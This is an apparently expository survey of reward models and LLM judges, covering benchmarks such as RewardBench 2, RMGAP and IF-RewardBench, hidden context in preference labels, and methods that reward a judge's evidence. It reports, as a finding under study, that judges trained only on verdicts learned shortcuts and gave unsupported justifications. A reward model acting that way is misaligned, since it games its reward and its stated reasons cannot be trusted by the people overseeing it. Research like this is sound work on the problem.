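Chen and colleagues reward evidence because a judge can choose the right answer and then justify the choice badly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both answers factually correct and preferred one for its structure. The human annotator preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

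Judges often reach the correct verdict but give a flawed critique. The researchers compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. Critiques were flawed in 44% of the correct verdicts by a 7B version of RM-R1, 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are approximate, since a language model measured how closely each critique matched the human one. A judge that raised a valid point the annotator hadn't mentioned could lose credit.

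The same researchers rarely found invalid reasoning behind right answers to mathematics problems, but a judge choosing between two answers can much more easily guess right. Suppose it has sound grounds for its verdict in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses the other 40. It gets about 20 of the guesses right, so it is about 80% accurate, but a quarter of its correct verdicts have no sound basis. Training that rewards only the verdict also reinforces whatever the judge wrote in those cases.

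Chen and colleagues' experiments show the effect. They started from the 8B model trained on the example judgements and compared several rewards:

| Reward in reinforcement learning | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Right verdict without matching evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Verdict plus evidence | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
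| Verdict times evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled the figure for unsupported verdicts. It raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where wrong answers can look more polished. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge had learned shortcuts that work mainly on easier pairs. The full method's drop in the last column is less surprising, because RightDiff trained on a similar measure of evidence. Its higher accuracy on RM-Bench is better support for the method.

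*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* found the same pattern in another judge. Training on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of its comparisons under individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. A judge that has already chosen answer A can rate A better under every criterion and still earn the full reward.

To fix this, the researchers added a separate model that judges one criterion at a time, without access to the other criteria or the judge's verdict. Its weights stay fixed while the judge trains. The judge receives extra reward when its comparisons agree with this model's, and a further signal guides it towards good criteria. With both additions, the accuracy of individual comparisons rose to 65.8% and that of final verdicts to 76.7%.

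These experiments all test whether a judge's reasons are correct, not whether they determine its verdict. Researchers could test whether they do by changing one written criterion, or which answer wins on it, and having the judge continue from the altered text. If the verdict rarely changed, the written comparison would be an explanation of a decision the model had already made.

### When written criteria lower accuracy

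A list of criteria, or rubric, can also mislead a judge that follows it faithfully. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write a rubric from each request and then judge the answers by it, much as GPT-4 had done on LLMBar. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%. Rubric-ARM, which trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, scored 60.8% with its rubrics and 62.0% without.

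To find out why, Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures. The rubric lacked an important criterion in 34.2% of them and was misaligned or too rigid in 24.1%. Both faults are likely when a model writes criteria without seeing the answers. Hiding the answers kept their polish from influencing GPT-4's criteria, but it can also make criteria irrelevant. RightDiff's list of differences is a compromise. It directs the criteria to the actual answers, but the model that writes the training examples doesn't see their full text.

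Rubrics from other models gave Qwen3-8B an uneven mix of gains and losses. The last column comes from the original RewardBench and the others from RewardBench 2, with accuracy in per cent:

| Source of rubric | Factuality | Focus | Precise instructions | Safety | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 52.2 | 74.4 | 30.0 | 69.6 | 64.6 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 43.1 | 76.7 | 37.8 | 42.4 | 68.8 |
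| Rubric-ARM-8B | 47.7 | 77.7 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.5 | 77.4 | 41.1 | 53.4 | 71.4 |

Rubrics from every source improved accuracy on Focus, precise instructions and Chat Hard, the three parts that depend most on fit to the request. The gains of 4 to 8 points on Chat Hard's 356 remaining pairs are more reliable than the gains on precise instructions, which come from only about 60 items. The same rubrics lowered accuracy on safety by 16 to 28 points and on factual errors by 2 to 9 points. These losses lowered the averages, but the gains give some support to the idea that a judge should state what the request requires.

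The losses on safety probably occur because criteria drawn from a harmful request describe an answer that complies with it, so a refusal fails them. RightDiff's instructions guard against this by forbidding blanket rules against refusals. Criteria may also be hard to write when quality is partly a matter of taste. In *RMGAP* (2026), an evaluation of 24 reward models on varied preferences, generative judges' accuracy dropped sharply on writing tasks.

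Yue and colleagues instead prepare guidance once for each kind of task. A language model writes a procedure and principles from 100 labelled cases, and the researchers keep the version that works best on those cases. The judge then receives the same text for every pair of that kind, rather than a new rubric each time. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5% and its safety score from 69.6% to 93.3%.

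Guidance written for one task did not always suit others. The guidance for Focus improved accuracy on Focus but reduced it on factual errors from 52% to about 41%. A judge told to prioritise relevance may overlook a false statement. The guidance also comes from cases in the same benchmark as the test items, so it may help partly by conveying which kinds of answers the benchmark labels as better.

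### Combining a score with written reasoning

A written verdict can lose information, since two long evaluations may both end in "7 out of 10" although one describes a better answer. Lee and colleagues' LatentRM therefore computes a numerical score from written reasoning. One model reads the prompt and all the candidate answers, writes a rubric, evaluates each answer and gives it a mark out of ten. A second model reads this text along with the prompt and answers. Its output layer computes each score from the hidden representation just before the written mark. The score is still a weighted sum, but the second model computes its representations after reading a comparison of the answers.

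The two models train together. The second learns from preference labels in the usual way, and the first receives a reward equal to the log-probability that the second gives to the correct ranking. Suppose one piece of reasoning leads to a probability of 0.9 for the correct ranking and another to 0.6. The rewards are ln 0.9 = −0.11 and ln 0.6 = −0.51, with an average of −0.31. Training makes the reasoning with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely, each in proportion to its reward's distance from the average, which here is 0.20. Training therefore favors reasoning that helps the second model, even if the written mark is wrong. Lee and colleagues found that the numerical score often recovered the right order in such cases.

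They compared LatentRM with an ordinary classifier trained on the same data, starting from the same Qwen model with four billion weights. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style misleads most, LatentRM scored 81.3% and the classifier 61.6%. On the easy pairs, LatentRM was slightly worse, scoring 83.5% to the classifier's 86.7%. Each result comes from a single training run.

The results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of prompts that demand reasoning, fit the view less well. LatentRM averaged 72.1% and the classifier 65.8%, but on the instruction-following subset LatentRM scored 55.4% and the classifier 64.1%. The three other models that wrote reasoning scored between 52.3% and 56.3% on that subset, not far above guessing. If writing mainly helped a judge check requirements, this subset should have shown a gain. The writing models may have done worse because they had to evaluate all the answers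 to a prompt in one list, while the classifier scored each answer separately. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of writing from the effect of the longer list.

Wu and colleagues' hybrid, F/S-RM, writes out reasoning only for pairs it is uncertain about. After reading both answers, it chooses A or B with its first token. Its confidence is measured by the gap between the probabilities of A and B and by their combined probability. If both measures fall below their averages for correctly judged training pairs, the judge reasons before giving a verdict. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes another hybrid, which decides whether to reason by checking the consistency of five parallel outputs.

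The saving matters because reasoning is slow. F/S-RM's 8B model takes 117 milliseconds to give an immediate verdict and about 27 seconds to give a reasoned one. Choosing the best of 16 answers by knockout requires 15 comparisons. These would take less than two seconds with immediate verdicts and nearly seven minutes with reasoning if run one after another.

Averaged over three benchmarks, F/S-RM scored 77.6% when it never reasoned, 84.2% when it always reasoned and 84.3% when it reasoned only if uncertain. Reasoning only if uncertain used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning. The reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, a harder test of factual and logical correctness, where the model was seldom confident.

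Since the same model judged the same pairs both ways, the results also show how often reasoning changed a verdict for better or worse:

| Benchmark | Reasoning corrected the verdict (%) | Reasoning spoiled the verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| RM-Bench | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| JudgeBench | 25.7 | 18.1 |

Reasoning helped on balance in all three, but on JudgeBench it reversed about seven correct verdicts for every ten wrong ones it corrected. Some of these changes may be random, because the reasoned verdicts came from sampled text.

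A hybrid that relies on confidence could have particular trouble with a polished answer to a slightly different prompt, because its immediate verdict might be both confident and wrong. Such errors were rare overall. The 8B model gave an immediate final verdict in 5,687 of 14,632 comparisons and was wrong in 214 of them. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those errors. Wu and colleagues don't report how many involved a good answer to a slightly different prompt.

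## The view that the preferred answer depends on context the prompt leaves out

A judge can write out what a request requires only if the request determines it, and many requests don't. Someone who asks how vaccines work may be a nurse or a ten-year-old, and which answer is better depends on who is asking. If the people who label training pairs have different readers, purposes or standards in mind, their labels partly reflect information that the reward model never receives. A reward model could then fit its labels as well as possible and still misjudge answers.

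### How far people agree

The usual evidence for this view is that people often disagree about which answer is better. Zeng and colleagues compare the 94% agreement on LLMBar with 66% in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) and 63% on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. They give 50% as the rate for guessing, but the difference in agreement is smaller than it looks from these figures.

For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers and could declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes ties in the 63% agreement figure, so random votes would agree 33% of the time. Without ties, agreement was 81%, against 50% for random votes. AlpacaFarm's annotators had to pick one answer, but the 66% compares one annotator with the majority vote of three others, which is steadier than one person's vote. If opinion split in the same proportion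 on every pair of answers, 66% agreement with the majority would mean about 62% agreement between two individuals.

LLMBar's expert readers saw pairs chosen to have an objectively better answer, and they knew to judge only which answer followed the instruction. That standard is a piece of context that annotators lack when they are asked simply for their preference.

People also contradict themselves, so disagreement isn't always a sign of missing context. To imitate human labels, AlpacaFarm combined 13 simulated annotators with different habits, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

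Suppose that 62 annotators in 100 choose the first answer because they imagine a different reader from the other 38. No scorer that is given only the prompt and the answers can match more than 62% of those labels. Hidden differences like this limit accuracy and narrow the gaps between scores. They don't easily explain accuracy far below 50%, such as the 17.9% that one AlpacaFarm reward model got on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs. A scorer that does that badly must consistently apply a different standard from the one the test uses.

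### What a reward model learns from divided labels

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects the labels but doesn't reach the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, instructions and lapses of judgement. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

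Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average. But the labels record only which answer each user prefers, not how much the choice matters to them. Since 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the answer without it scores about 1.4 higher.

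With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another answer to the same prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for an ideal case with unlimited labels and a model free to give each answer any score. At the lowest loss, every answer y satisfies:

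average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(y) − s(z)]))

The left side is the Borda count and the right side rises with s(y), so the answer with the higher count must have the higher score.

Imagine three answers to the question about vaccines: a technical one, a simple one and a general one that is neither. The annotators have different readers in mind:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
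|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Technical | General | Simple |
| 45% | Simple | General | Technical |
| 5% | General | Technical | Simple |
| 5% | General | Simple | Technical |

The general answer beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so it gets the highest score, although only 10% of annotators ranked it first. Halpern and colleagues note that critics of the Borda rule have long complained that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

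Hidden context may contribute even to errors on clear requests. Training on vague prompts may lead a reward model to favour answers that would serve many people tolerably well. If that tendency carries over to a precise prompt, the model may score a broadly useful answer above the one the user requested. The theorem doesn't show that the tendency carries over, because it treats each prompt separately.

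The ranking also depends on which answers the developers sampled, so adding several near-copies of one answer can change how the others rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that identifying the types of annotator behind the labels requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairs. However, when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit.

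Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case in which they knew the hidden context. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs labelled for helpfulness and pairs labelled for harmlessness, and a model trained on both doesn't know which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving one:

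| Training labels | Harmful answer preferred (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The last row comes from a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, which reflects disagreement over its score. Ranking answers by a value near the bottom of the range penalises that disagreement. This nearly halved the preference for harmful answers and lowered helpfulness by two points. Predicting a range didn't help by itself, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time without the cautious ranking.

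### Judging within a stated context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose to split the judgement in two. A model first infers the context, such as who is asking and why, and then compares the answers within it. Write d(c) for the true score gap in the actual context c, m(c) for the model's estimate of that gap, and g for the context the model guesses. Then:

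|d(c) − m(g)| ≤ |d(c) − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(g)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the context, and the second is the error added by guessing the wrong context. Suppose the technical answer should score 2 points higher than the other answer when the reader is a nurse. If told that the reader is a nurse, the model scores it 1.5 points higher. Without that information, the model guesses that the reader is a child and scores the technical answer 1 point lower. The total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from judging and 2.5 from guessing. A model that judges well in any stated context would therefore only need to identify the right context.

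More specific context makes the answers easier to judge, but it is also harder to infer from the prompt. In the extreme case, a context such as "the first answer is better" would make judging trivial, but inferring it would be as hard as the original task. In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) automate the inference by having a language model write criteria for each prompt before scoring. They report a gain of 2.1% on RewardBench.

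To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 cases in which a change of context reverses the preference. Each context comes in two forms, a one-sentence criterion and a scenario. For example, one prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A scenario about a student in a nutrition class favours the answer that covers nutrition and history, while one about a student entering a business competition favours the answer that covers the topping's effect on the food industry. In a blind check of 100 cases of each form, people chose the intended answer 97% of the time with criteria and 95% with scenarios.

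Without the context, every scorer should get about 50%, because the same two answers appear with both labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Kind | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | classifier | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | classifier | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | classifier trained on reversals | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
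| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | generative | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

The two ordinary classifiers chose correctly nearly nine times out of ten when they had the criterion. Since the answers stayed the same, only the added text could have produced this accuracy, so these models don't ignore what comes before the answer. The cases are easy, though, because the researchers wanted labels that nobody would dispute. When the models were given scenarios and had to work out what the situation called for, accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower for every model in the table except Mistral CARM.

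Mistral CARM is Mistral RM with further training on reversed preferences and general pairs. Its gain supports the view that reward models need better comparisons as much as the view that the preferred answer depends on missing context, because a model can't use an answer's polish to predict a label that reverses while the answers stay the same.

Supplying the context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion to ordinary pairs of answers. The criterion asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers higher, so a model that followed it would mostly disagree with the original labels. Mistral RM still agreed with 64.8% of the original labels in a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39.3%.

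The benefit was also smaller on real preferences. On 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, adding a context that GPT-4 inferred from the prompt and the two answers raised Mistral RM's accuracy from 77.6% to 79.3% and CARM's from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's preferred answer, its contexts raised accuracy to 85.9% and 90.9%, respectively, but such a context can simply reveal that preference. The benefit of knowing what those users actually wanted probably lies between these results.

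When a prompt leaves out context about a particular user, a reward model's accuracy for that user can fall below 50%. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test cases as each user would. Without a profile, CARM agreed with one of the users only 31.3% of the time, because that user's preferences conflicted with its defaults. Agreement rose to 76.4% when CARM was given a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of the user's choices.

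### Four answers, each right for a different request

*RMGAP* adds the missing context to the request. For each of its 1,097 items, language models wrote four answers to one prompt, varying their formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new request for each answer. The request describes a situation in which that answer is the best choice, but does not name its style. In one item, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone preparing documents for a criminal case, and a long, chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

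A scorer that ignored the prompt would get 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four, since each answer is right for exactly one of the four requests. One older classifier, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0% and 25.2%. Of the 24 models, the Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier built on Qwen3 8B had the highest accuracy on pairs, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a far larger chat model that ranked all four answers in one list, had the highest accuracy on sets of four, at 49.27%, just ahead of the Skywork classifier at 49.16%.

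If a model is 70% accurate, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly under both requests is 40 percentage points higher than the share it ranks wrongly under both. For the reward models that Shen and colleagues trained in 2023, the difference on Contrast Instructions was 7 points. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the best current classifiers' rankings clearly depend on the request. These classifiers still choose the wrong answer from a set of four about half the time.

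Some results are lower than a scorer that ignores the prompt would get. Llama 3.1 8B, which gave each answer a mark out of ten, scored 30.0% on pairs and 9.6% on sets of four. The benchmark counts a tie as an error, and whole-number marks often tie, so these low scores probably come from ties rather than a preference for the wrong style.

The researchers also paraphrased each request twice and checked whether all three wordings led to the same ranking of the four answers. The Skywork classifier gave the same ranking for 58% of requests. Qwen3-235B and a 7B Qwen model, which both ranked the answers in a list, did so for only 16% and 1.6%, while random rankings would match about 0.2% of the time. The two Qwen models received the answers in a random order, so some of their inconsistency may come from that order rather than the wording.

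Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, because a scorer that ignored the prompt would never change its ranking. The two implicit reward models were consistent for 59% and 56% of requests, about as often as the Skywork classifier, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%. The consistency measure is also strict, since a request counts as a failure if two wrong answers swap places, even when the right answer stays on top.

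Missing context can't easily explain the errors on *RMGAP*, because each request describes the situation. Two answers may still suit some requests almost equally well. Language models did most of the quality control, and people inspected 20% of the items.

### When annotators overlook the difference

An annotator may know the purpose of a request and still miss what separates the answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share choosing one answer divided by the share choosing the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the score gap. In Xing's model, they are:

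log-odds = default + attention × true gap

The default covers influences such as the order of the answers. Attention measures how strongly the true difference in quality affects the annotator's choice. A gap of 0.2 with attention of 1 and a gap of 2 with attention of 0.1 both lead 55% of annotators to choose the better answer, so we can't tell from the labels whether two answers are nearly equal or differ in a way that is hard to notice. When attention is a tenth as high, it also takes roughly a hundred times as many labels to find out which answer is better.

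If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, it only stretches or shrinks the scores. If it varies, there may be no set of scores that reproduces the choices. Score gaps always cancel around a loop:

[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0

A single scalar reward can therefore reproduce the choices only if the log-odds also add up to zero around every loop of compared answers. Xing proves that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. In Xing's three-answer example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. At one setting of the example, attention varies as follows:

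| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

The log-odds favor A over B by 0.4 and B over C by 2.0, which together put A ahead of C by 2.4, but the direct comparison puts A ahead of C by only 0.4. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. This could happen if B and C work through a problem in the same way, so that C's mistake stands out beside B, while A uses a different method and is harder to compare with either.

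A reward model trained equally often on all three pairs ranks B above A because its ranking follows the Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. The model therefore ranks the second-best answer first, even though the majority was right about every pair.

When annotators assume different purposes, their majority preferences can even form a cycle. If three equal groups of annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best single set of scores gives all three answers the same value.

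Xing looked for such conflicts in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 chatbots. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect is small, since the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a possible 1 bit, and it is weaker if ties count as half a vote for each side. These scores rate whole chatbots across many prompts and users, so the result is only weak evidence of how often conflicts arise among answers to one prompt.

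A model that predicts preferences directly from both answers, without scoring each one, can represent such loops. However, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares this pairwise model with a scalar reward model in an example where a scalar reward would suffice. The scalar model combines all the comparisons that involve an answer, whereas the pairwise model learns each pair separately. With K answers, the bound on the pairwise model's largest error is about √K times as large, or about four times for 16 answers, which leaves more errors for a policy to exploit.

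Catching overlooked differences takes better checking rather than a fuller description of the user. In the annotation experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, search engines and other tools for checking answers helped more than a description of what the request called for.

### Why LLMBar's wrong answers stay wrong

Someone who asks for the surface area of a particular cube needs the number, whatever context the prompt leaves out. A student might also like to see the method, but a general formula alone would not answer the question. Similarly, a paragraph on Catalan culture does not help someone who asks what happened in Catalonia on a given date. Defending such answers would usually require assuming that users want something other than what they asked for. LLMBar's expert readers seldom disagreed about pairs like these.

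The experts knew that following the instruction came first, a standard that reward models usually lack. People who label ordinary preferences may sometimes prefer an informative answer that narrowly misses the instruction. As a judge, GPT-4 gained nearly 15 points on Neighbor when it was given rules that put the instruction first, which suggests that some of its errors occurred because the prompt left the standard out.

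The effect appears to be smaller for classifiers. Pitis and colleagues wrote a suitable context for each subset of RewardBench, which includes the LLMBar pairs. With this context, Mistral RM's accuracy across the benchmark rose from 81.8% to 83.3%, a reduction of about 8% in its errors. CARM, which was trained to use context, improved from 83.8% to 87.1% and made about a fifth fewer errors. A model that used the added text more reliably might gain more, but most of both classifiers' errors remained even after the researchers had stated the standard.

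## Which kind of reward model notices a small change in the request

If reward models need only better comparisons, a well-trained classifier should detect a small change in a request as reliably as a judge that writes out its reasons. It should do worse if written reasoning is necessary. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) tests both kinds of model on the same items, and its results differ sharply between answers to the wrong request and answers that break an exact constraint.

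### How RewardBench 2 makes its wrong answers

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% are previously unreleased requests that people typed to chatbots, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

For the 495 items in the Focus domain, a language model slightly rewrites a user's request and chatbots answer the rewritten versions. Each item has one correct answer, which responds to the original request, and three wrong answers, which respond to rewritten versions. In one item, the user wants the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers discuss how the bombings affected international relations, the environment and American public opinion. The researchers checked the method by hand, but not every item.

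The 160 items in the Precise Instruction Following domain each add a constraint to a user's request, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Each item has four answers, and a program checks that exactly one obeys the constraint. All four come from the same chat model, which keeps writing quality about equal. The researchers also dropped constraints that tended to make the answers worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. A reward model therefore has to check the constraint, because it can't identify the right answer by topic or polish.

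### Scores on the two domains

For chat models acting as judges, Malik and colleagues tried two methods, a choice among the four answers and a separate mark out of ten for each, and reported the better result. The table gives best-of-four accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Kind | Focus | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | classifier | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | classifier | 96.4 | 50.0 |
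| INF-ORM (70B) | classifier | 90.3 | 41.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | generative | 92.1 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | generative | 86.2 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | generative | 84.1 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | generative | 80.5 | 61.9 |

On Focus, the best classifier made 8 mistakes in 495 items and Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly a hundred. Among the 21 top models that the researchers list, the 15 reward models not marked as judges also did better on Focus than the four chat models, with a median of 95% compared with 85%. On precise instructions, the chat models did better, with a median of 56% compared with 43%.

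The remaining two models are versions of LMUnit, a specialised evaluator that the researchers count as a judge. Both scored about 97% on Focus. The four chat models had only their instructions to define a good answer, so training may explain more of the gap on Focus than the form of the output does.

Most classifiers were poor at checking exact constraints, but the best one still came first. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 7 items out of 160, which could easily be chance. The results therefore don't show that classifiers can't check constraints. Recognising an answer to the wrong request was much easier, and every model in the table scored at least 18 points higher on that than on precise instructions.

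These scores date from 2025, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since had successors. In 2026, Yue and colleagues tested a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 88.6% on Focus and 45.0% on precise instructions. When they gave it fixed written guidance for each domain, its scores rose to 92.3% and 76.1%. The 76.1% on precise instructions is higher than Skywork-Reward-V2's 66.3%, but it comes from only 60 items and has a margin of error of about 11 points. Across the five domains in that experiment, the judge averaged 86.8% with guidance, while Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 84.7% on the full versions of the same domains.

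A fixed guidance text raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 31 points, which suggests that the model could already check many of the constraints but had not done so carefully or had not treated them as decisive. Guidance prepared in the same way raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 30.0% to 42.8%. The smaller model may be unable to do some of the checks even when the guidance includes them.

Training a judge to reason before it judges was not enough either. Yue and colleagues also tested two versions of RM-R1 and two Reward Reasoning Models, which scored between 64% and 79% on Focus and between 21% and 37% on precise instructions. Specialised reasoning judges also trail on averages over the whole benchmark. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 71.0% for the 32B version of RM-R1, against 84.1% for the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2. A 32B Qwen3 judge with prepared rubrics came much closer, at 82.3%.

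### Why Focus is easier than Neighbor

Scores are high on Focus but low on LLMBar's Neighbor subset, where many reward models did worse than guessing. Differences in how the two sets were built may explain the gap. Each Neighbor item pairs a right answer from a weak model with a wrong one from a stronger source, and the subset keeps only pairs that ChatGPT tended to misjudge. Focus draws both right and wrong answers from the same pool of eight chat models and doesn't filter out easy items.

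These differences alone could produce a very large gap in accuracy. Suppose a scorer adds an answer's appeal to its fit with the request, and weights the two the same way in both tests. The right answer leads by 1.0 in fit, and appeal varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the wrong answer also has an average advantage of 1.5 in appeal, as it might in Neighbor, the scorer chooses correctly in about 24% of pairs. If all the answers have the same average appeal, as in Focus, it picks the right one of four about 82% of the time.

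Scores from real models also suggest that Focus is easier. The 8B Skywork-Reward classifier from 2024 picked the right answer in 96.2% of Focus items, so it misjudged at most 3.8% of the pairs in those items. It misjudged 12.7% of the pairs in Chat Hard, most of which come from LLMBar. DeepSeek-V4-Flash without guidance scored 88.6% on Focus and 80.1% on Chat Hard, even though guessing would score 25% on Focus and 50% on Chat Hard.

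The rewritten requests may also differ more than "slightly" implies. In the atomic bomb example, each wrong answer names a different topic in its opening sentence, so a classifier could reject all three by matching topics, without detecting a changed condition. A score of 98.4% is good evidence that a classifier can recognise an answer to a related question when that answer is no more polished than the right one. It is little evidence of how the classifier would perform when the wrong answer is more polished or differs from the right one by a single number.

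### Requests with several conditions

Developers can use a program instead of a reward model to check some constraints, but many requests also contain conditions that a reader must judge, such as a suitable tone. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 requests with an average of 5.4 conditions each. Of these requests, 202 involve a longer conversation and 247 involve a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over what the user asks.

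For each request, one chat model wrote eight answers. Programs checked whether the answers met each condition where a suitable program existed, and two annotators checked the other conditions. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every condition the other meets and at least one more. For example, an answer with the right length and tone beats one with only the right length. If one answer has only the right length and another only the right tone, the benchmark doesn't rank them. Annotators removed ambiguous pairs and pairs whose answers differed greatly in other respects, which left 9,145 pairs.

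The benchmark scores rankings by Kendall's correlation, which, leaving ties aside, is the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Random rankings score about 0, and a score of 0.5 means three pairs in four are in the right order. General chat models ranked the answers both by checking each one against a list of the conditions and by comparing whole answers two at a time without the list. Specialised reward models only compared whole answers, and the classifiers among them did this by scoring each answer separately.

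| Judge | With a list of conditions | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | not tested | 0.133 |
| Reward Reasoning Model (32B) | not tested | 0.072 |
| RM-R1 (32B) | not tested | 0.052 |

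Wen and colleagues conclude that specialised reward models generalise poorly. Skywork-Reward-V2, a classifier, ranked only about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with about 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. But written reasoning alone can't explain that difference, because the classifier matched Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, and outperformed both reward models trained to reason. The strong general models that did better differ from the classifier in size and training as well as in how they judge.

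The lists of conditions helped all nine general models that did both tasks. This supports the idea that a judge should state what a request requires before comparing the answers. However, people had corrected the lists by hand, which made them better than what most judges would write for themselves.

Reasoning seemed to help most when the model had a list to work through. Turning off GLM-4.6's thinking mode lowered its correlation from 0.422 to 0.284 with the list, but only from 0.270 to 0.253 without it. The same change lowered Qwen3-32B's correlation by about 0.03 with the list and 0.02 without it.

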